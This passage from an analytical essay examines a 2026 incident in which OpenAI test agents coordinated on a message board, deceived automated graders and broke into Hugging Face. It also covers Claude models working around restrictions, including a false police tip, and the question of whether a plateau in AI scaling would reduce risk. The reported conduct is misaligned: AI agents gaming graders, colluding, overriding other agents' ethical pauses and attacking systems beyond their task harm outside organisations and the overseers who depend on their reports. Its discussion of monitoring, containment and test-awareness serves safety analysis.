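Another explanation gives the models a larger role. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and traces it partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. The agents also rarely gave up. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the incident as a warning to the whole industry rather than as its own mistake, but the outside investigators were just as alarmed by the agents' behavior.

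Cotra thinks better-secured tests won't be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls relying only on them a "losing battle", since agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to find out how to train models that aren't motivated to cheat.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) deny that the agents went rogue. Ken Archer is a philosopher who works at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They argue that a truly general intelligence can reconsider whether its plans make sense when the world frustrates them. In their view, language models can't do this. The models are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story their instructions began and never recognize it as absurd. Archer and Suhendra therefore see apparent rebellion as a sign of how limited the systems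 are.

The futility of the attack fits this account well. A sensible person given an impossible task would say so, and would not spend days breaking into another company to satisfy a grader that wasn't checking. But some agents objected. One reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left. Another decided that it should not harm real systems and paused, but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO". Archer and Suhendra could reply that these agents were only extending a different plot, but then it is hard to say what behavior would count against their theory.

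Even if they are right, that is little practical comfort, because a system's inability to tell when its task has become absurd is itself dangerous, and they accept that such systems pose risks. They disagree with Bostrom about future systems. They expect real generality to bring the ability to question a goal, while the orthogonality thesis implies that a system could question its goal, understand it perfectly and still keep it. People do this too. For example, fraudsters who reflect on a fraud often still conclude that it is a good plan.

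The incident also falls between Gruetzemacher's categories of loss of control. The agents adapted to what staff did, so it was not a simple accident. But it was not fully adversarial, because OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the automated graders and little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The agents' behavior was directed at getting a passing score, which mostly did not depend on people.

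### Weaker models, or better practice

Weaker models would probably not have done the same thing under the same lapses. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes ExploitGym results that researchers published in May. The two best models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved 157 and 120 of the 898 tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 54, and the other models solved fewer than 15 each. Weaker models might well have left notes for each other and tried to cheat, but getting out required exploiting several flaws that nobody had known about, and most models were poor at exploiting even the flaws described to them.

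The size of the group mattered as well as the skill of each agent. Suppose a break-in takes five separate discoveries, and each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of making any particular one. A single agent would make all five with a probability of (1/1,000)^5, or one in a million billion. But if 1,200 agents share what they find, the chance that at least one of them makes a given discovery is

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70,

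and the chance that the group makes all five is 0.70^5, or about 17%.

If each agent were ten times worse at discovery, the group's chance of making a given discovery would fall to about 11.3%, and its chance of making all five to 0.113^5, or about one in 54,000. The numbers are invented, and real discoveries aren't independent, but the example shows how a tenfold improvement in skill can turn a practically impossible attack into one with a real chance of success, provided the agents can talk to each other. The message board was therefore as important as the models' ability, and people inside OpenAI had seen the board in May.

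OpenAI's own experiments suggest that the same models would have been much less likely to break into Hugging Face under good practice. The instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack computers outside their task by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Stopping the test on 27 June would have required no new technology.

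These results come from the company with the most to gain from showing that the problem is fixable. It also improved its monitors after studying the incident, so they may work less well against new kinds of misbehavior. And a 100-fold reduction is less impressive when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, because a few would still misbehave and might recruit others.

Good practice is also hard to define here. OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards to find out what the models could do without them. The Chernobyl reactor also exploded during a safety test. Measuring a danger requires creating some of it, so a test needs stronger containment than the finished product, but OpenAI's test had weaker containment.

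Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks already implied that leading models could carry out such an attack. The company therefore had reason to expect trouble. The attack required both the models' ability and the lapses, which were the kind Vaughan found at NASA.

### Other incidents of 2026

Other companies besides OpenAI have lost control of their agents. After the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Google disclosed a similar incident, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *New York Times* report. The summary also mentions more than ten cases at OpenAI. In some of them, OpenAI's systems tried without instructions to break into organizations,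 including American government websites.

These disclosures make it harder to blame one unusually careless company. They don't show whether the deeper cause is the models or the institutions, because the leading companies train their models in similar ways and are all competing with one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blames both. In 杨's summary, he faults OpenAI for poor security and for careless training that left its models inclined to behave dangerously, and he doesn't think its competitors are much better.

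In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government sites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the false tip.

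Haiku 4.5 is a small model that was already well behind the leading ones. It could not have broken into Hugging Face, but filling in a form on a public website takes no special skill. Weak models can therefore get out of their makers' control in small ways, and a stronger model that behaves the same way can do more damage.

The deadliest case by far involves no escape, and AI's part in it is in dispute. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American forces were using Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which had helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that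 its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

If the officials are right, this was an ordinary failure that AI made worse. Outdated intelligence has led armies to bomb the wrong building before. It is unclear whether analysts would have caught the mistake if the system had produced targets more slowly. The answer does not depend on whether the AI had goals of its own, and a much less capable system could have produced the same result.

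### What an investigation would need

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how much of the Hugging Face attack to blame on the company and how much on its models. Part of the difficulty is logical. Imagine that investigators could rerun the summer many times and count how often agents broke into another company:

| | Lapses as they were | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Same models** | 40% | 1% |
| **Weaker models** | 1% | 0% |

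With these invented figures, either fixing the lapses or using weaker models would have cut the chance of a break-in from 40% to 1%. The two causes can't be given shares that add up to 100%, because the attack needed both. If weaker models had broken in 35% of the time, the lapses would deserve nearly all the blame. So an investigation should try to estimate the real figures for the table.

Investigators would need the research model and a sealed copy of OpenAI's test network to rerun the test while changing one thing at a time, for example by removing the impossible tasks, preventing the agents from communicating, or turning on the monitors. They would also need the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company has not published them.

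The public so far knows much less about the other half of the inquiry, which concerns the staff. The open questions are why the people who saw the message board in May did not tell the security leaders, who decided in June that the test could go on, and whether a release date affected that decision. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Answering these questions would take emails, internal messages and interviews under legal protection.

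The outside review could not do this. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the company's response. The three investigators had six days on the premises, and OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report, though they state that they disclosed every important removal. They also acknowledge that they weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. They had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe that agent deceived them, but they can't be sure.

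They got further than anyone else has, and a voluntary review with generous access is much better than none. But an investigator who depends on an invitation can't press very hard. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company accused them of breaching trust over sensitive information. They dispute this, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more reluctant to talk to outsiders.

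An independent body would therefore need the power to demand documents, protect witnesses and publish its findings without the company's approval, much as accident investigators have in aviation. State attorneys general can already demand some of these documents. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked the company to preserve its records. But their job is to find out whether a company broke the law, not why its agents attacked.

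Companies would also have to report how many tests they ran without incident. A dozen incidents in 1,000 tests would suggest that the models are badly trained, while a dozen in ten million would suggest that they usually behave and that the companies' main problem is noticing when they don't.

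## Whether a plateau in AI scaling would remove the danger

Weaker models probably couldn't have broken into Hugging Face, so much of the danger depends on whether models keep getting stronger. Developers have long improved models by scaling, which means using more computing power and data. Some people argue that scaling is leveling off, so superintelligence isn't coming, and that without it an AI catastrophe isn't a serious risk.

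The first step is wrong about 2026, because AI progress has not stopped. It could still stop later, so it matters how much safer that would make people.

### Why people thought scaling had ended

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. In post-training, developers teach it to use what it has learned for practical tasks, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. A finished model can also use more computing power on each question by reasoning at length before it answers. "Scaling" used to refer mostly to pretraining, so even if pretraining reached a plateau, models could still improve through post-training and longer reasoning.

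In late 2024, news outlets declared scaling dead because larger pretraining runs were no longer yielding enough improvement. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* covers the following year. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. GPT-5 followed that summer with less pretraining than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much computing as the one before, and continuing that trend would have taken about 10^27 operations.

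Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, has a more mundane explanation: OpenAI didn't have enough chips. It had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 operations would have tied up about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Reasoning models meanwhile offered similar gains for far less money.

Two later arguments are mostly about which methods will work. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the link between computing power and performance has become unreliable, and points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Hooker also sat on the 12-member panel behind Stanford's AI100 report, which comes out every five years. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel credits scaling with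 the main advances since 2021, but thinks that new, high-quality data is running short and that computing for the leading models costs too much. It expects progress to continue through smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and OpenAI published new evidence 12 days later.

### What the companies' own figures show

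OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements of the company's pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability, p, that it gives to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does this for every token in a body of text and averages the results:

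loss = average of −ln(p).

A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, has a loss of 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November reached 0.732. At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the unreleased model assigned it 48%.

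The improvement was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better by this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The people who announced a plateau had therefore noticed something real about OpenAI's pretraining. They went wrong if they took it for a plateau in ability. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives capability scores that Anthropic calculated by combining many tests:

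| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the score rose by 22 points. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3 despite having better pretraining.

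Then pretraining progress picked up again too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Improvement in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much.

OpenAI measured the loss in this curve on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it's possible.

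Anthropic's figures make an artifact less likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helps build its models, published their losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) in response to Pachocki. The two companies' numbers aren't comparable, but Anthropic's loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.025 in seven months of 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates the pace in 2026, because it ends with an unreleased model and so leaves out the wait before release. That model scores 186.3 for capability, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released.

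None of this shows that bigger training runs made the difference. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against computing power, which would help to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. A partial answer comes from Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, who says, according to 机器之心, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to keep up the old trend. Hooker and the AI100 panel therefore have a point about brute force, but capability can clearly keep rising even if training runs stop growing. Computing power still matters, since companies need a great deal of it for experiments and reinforcement learning.

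AI progress seems to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of one company. Its main estimate, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI help with research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

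The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. But even 1.1 is an acceleration, so nothing in the range suggests a plateau.

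In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown*, Kahn (2026) reports that the proof alarmed researchers, who reason that a system able to do that could probably also improve the design of AI models.

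Mathematics is also where one would expect AI to do best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, which limits models to five attempts at unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. Progress may be slower in work that is hard to check, such as political strategy. An AI system would probably need some skill in such work to take over a country, but it would need much less to break into a hospital's network.

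### The danger at a fixed level of capability

Suppose that the best models stopped improving tomorrow. People would go on finding uses for them, and every use is another chance for something to go wrong. If one agent run in 10 million ends in a serious failure, then a million runs a year would produce

1,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.1 expected failures,

or one every ten years. A billion runs a year would produce

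1,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 100 expected failures,

or about two a week, from exactly the same model. If one serious failure in 10,000 became a catastrophe, the yearly chance of catastrophe would rise from one in 100,000 to about 1%.

The failure rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The calculation also spreads the failures evenly, although copies of a model may go wrong together, as about 700 agents did in July. Failing together wouldn't change the expected number of failing runs, but many would fail at once, when people are least able to cope. Slow adoption would help by limiting the number of runs, though it wouldn't hold back attackers.

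The harm from each failure could also grow. A model that misunderstands an instruction does less damage if it can only draft a payment than if it can send the money. People tend to grant such permissions after a period without trouble, and a model that everybody has used for five years would seem much safer than one released last month. Some of that trust would be deserved, but a record of drafting payments is weak evidence of what will happen once the model can send them.

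A plateau would also let the models that anyone can download catch up with the best closed ones, which are reportedly only three to six months ahead. While the leading developers keep advancing, that gap gives them some time to warn people and fix what a new model can break. Anthropic tried to use such a lead in April, when it limited the release of Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability. If the leaders stopped advancing, the gap could close within about half a year, and after that no company could switch off the most capable models. Whether the gap closes depends on why progress stopped. If good methods had run out, followers would soon learn the existing ones, but if the cost of computing were the obstacle, they might never afford the last few steps, and governments might forbid them to publish the results.

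Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 show that harm can grow without new kinds of attack. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in attacks since September by people using AI agents. CyberScoop reported that the attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Recent improvements in AI had made such tools practical, so the rise isn't a clear example of danger growing while AI capability stays fixed. But attackers who rely on cheap models don't need another breakthrough, and many more people could copy them even if the models never improved again.

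A plateau in pretraining alone might make models less trustworthy, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan makes this argument against Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based on loss, but it applies equally to a natural plateau. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to seek high scores by any means. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

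Kaplan has some evidence that stronger pretraining reduces misaligned behavior. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, the smallest model scored 3.19 for misaligned behavior and the largest scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may have made it behave better. OpenAI worries that better pretraining could make models harder to monitor, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Both effects could be real, and four models from one company aren't enough to tell which is larger.

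### What a plateau would remove, and the time it would give

A lasting plateau near the present level would still remove much of the danger. Nobody would face a system that could outthink humanity, and AI could not improve itself faster than people could follow. The takeover Christiano describes requires AI better than people at almost everything. Even Amodei's botnet requires a swarm more capable than the one in July. People might suffer many smaller disasters, but they would know the systems' limits and could expect another chance after a mistake.

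A plateau would also give defenders time. When a new model arrives every few months, it finds software flaws that the last one missed, and repairs have to begin again. If models stopped improving, defenders could run the best one on their own systems, fix what it found, and expect later attackers to find little more in the same code. This requires people to install the fixes, and WannaCry spread 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. But ordinary diligence could achieve a lot, since the National Cyber Security Centre thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

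A plateau would also help safety managers, because their job would change little from year to year, like that of an aircraft carrier's crew. They could then measure how often each kind of failure happened and work steadily to reduce it.

Developers would have to work very fast, however. If use grew from a million runs a year to a billion over ten years, it would double about every year. Developers would then have to halve the failure rate about every year to keep the expected number of serious failures at 0.1 a year. Commercial aviation roughly halved its risk per passenger only once a decade. At that pace, the expected number of failures would reach 50 a year by the end of the ten years.

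### How long it would have to last

A plateau protects people only while it continues. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, treat it as one of four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

- *Technical plateau:* the science proves too hard, so nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
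- *Oversight:* some systems would destroy humanity if they could, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Only one of the four stories has to come true for the danger to be averted. The paper argues that people who dismiss the risk must believe at least one of them and should say which. That seems fair, since the only reason people give is often that "scaling is over."

Cappelen and colleagues consider a time frame of a few thousand years, which makes a lasting technical plateau much harder to believe in. They discuss two reasons to expect a plateau: planning ability can't come from scaling, and developers will run out of human text while models learn badly from text written by other models. They reply that these may be good reasons to expect slow progress for some decades, but not for millennia. A third reason is that intelligence may not be a single quantity, so "superintelligence"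 may not describe anything. But it would be hard to deny that a mind that had ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster was more powerful than a person.

They also think AI could threaten humanity without being superintelligent. Millions of systems at about the human level might run much of the economy and weaponry, and then come into conflict with people. So to remove the danger, the technical plateau would have to arrive early enough to rule out those systems, as well as any that would let terrorists destroy humanity.

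The framework makes it easy to see how confident a skeptic has to be. Let t be the chance of a technical plateau, and d the chance that humanity is destroyed if there isn't one. The risk from extremely powerful AI is then

(1 − t) × d.

If d is 20%, someone who gives a plateau a 50% chance should still put the risk at 10%. For the plateau alone to bring the risk down to 1%, t would have to be 95%. A skeptic could also defend a much smaller d, but that means arguing for one of the other three stories, and the plateau would no longer be the reason the risk is low.

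In 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought language models would probably never transform the world, but he still worried about AI. He was annoyed that people took the limits of language models as proof that AI posed no existential risk. The case for that risk is older than language models and doesn't depend on them. A different kind of AI could still be dangerous, and researchers could invent and refine one within 10 or 20 years.

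Byrnes expects systems built more like the human brain, with reinforcement learning in a central role, to be harder to make safe than language models. They might not need much scaling, either. Byrnes estimates that the brain does less computing per second than one good AI chip. If that is right, a shortage of chips or data would give little protection against the next design. Byrnes also suspected, without much confidence, that a pause in scaling would lead more researchers to look for new designs and so speed up their discovery.

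In June 2026 Byrnes kept the argument but withdrew the word "plateau". Byrnes pointed out that chess programs get better every year and will never take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. This version is compatible with the year's results in mathematics and is harder to refute than the claim that progress has stopped. It is also less reassuring, because nobody can say in advance which skills the models must lack for people to stay safe.

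Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train language models, so some of what worried Byrnes about later designs may apply to the systems that companies already sell. If a very different design comes next, some of the work done during a plateau would still be useful, since patched software resists any attacker. But methods that depend on reading a model's written reasoning might be useless against a system that doesn't reason in words.
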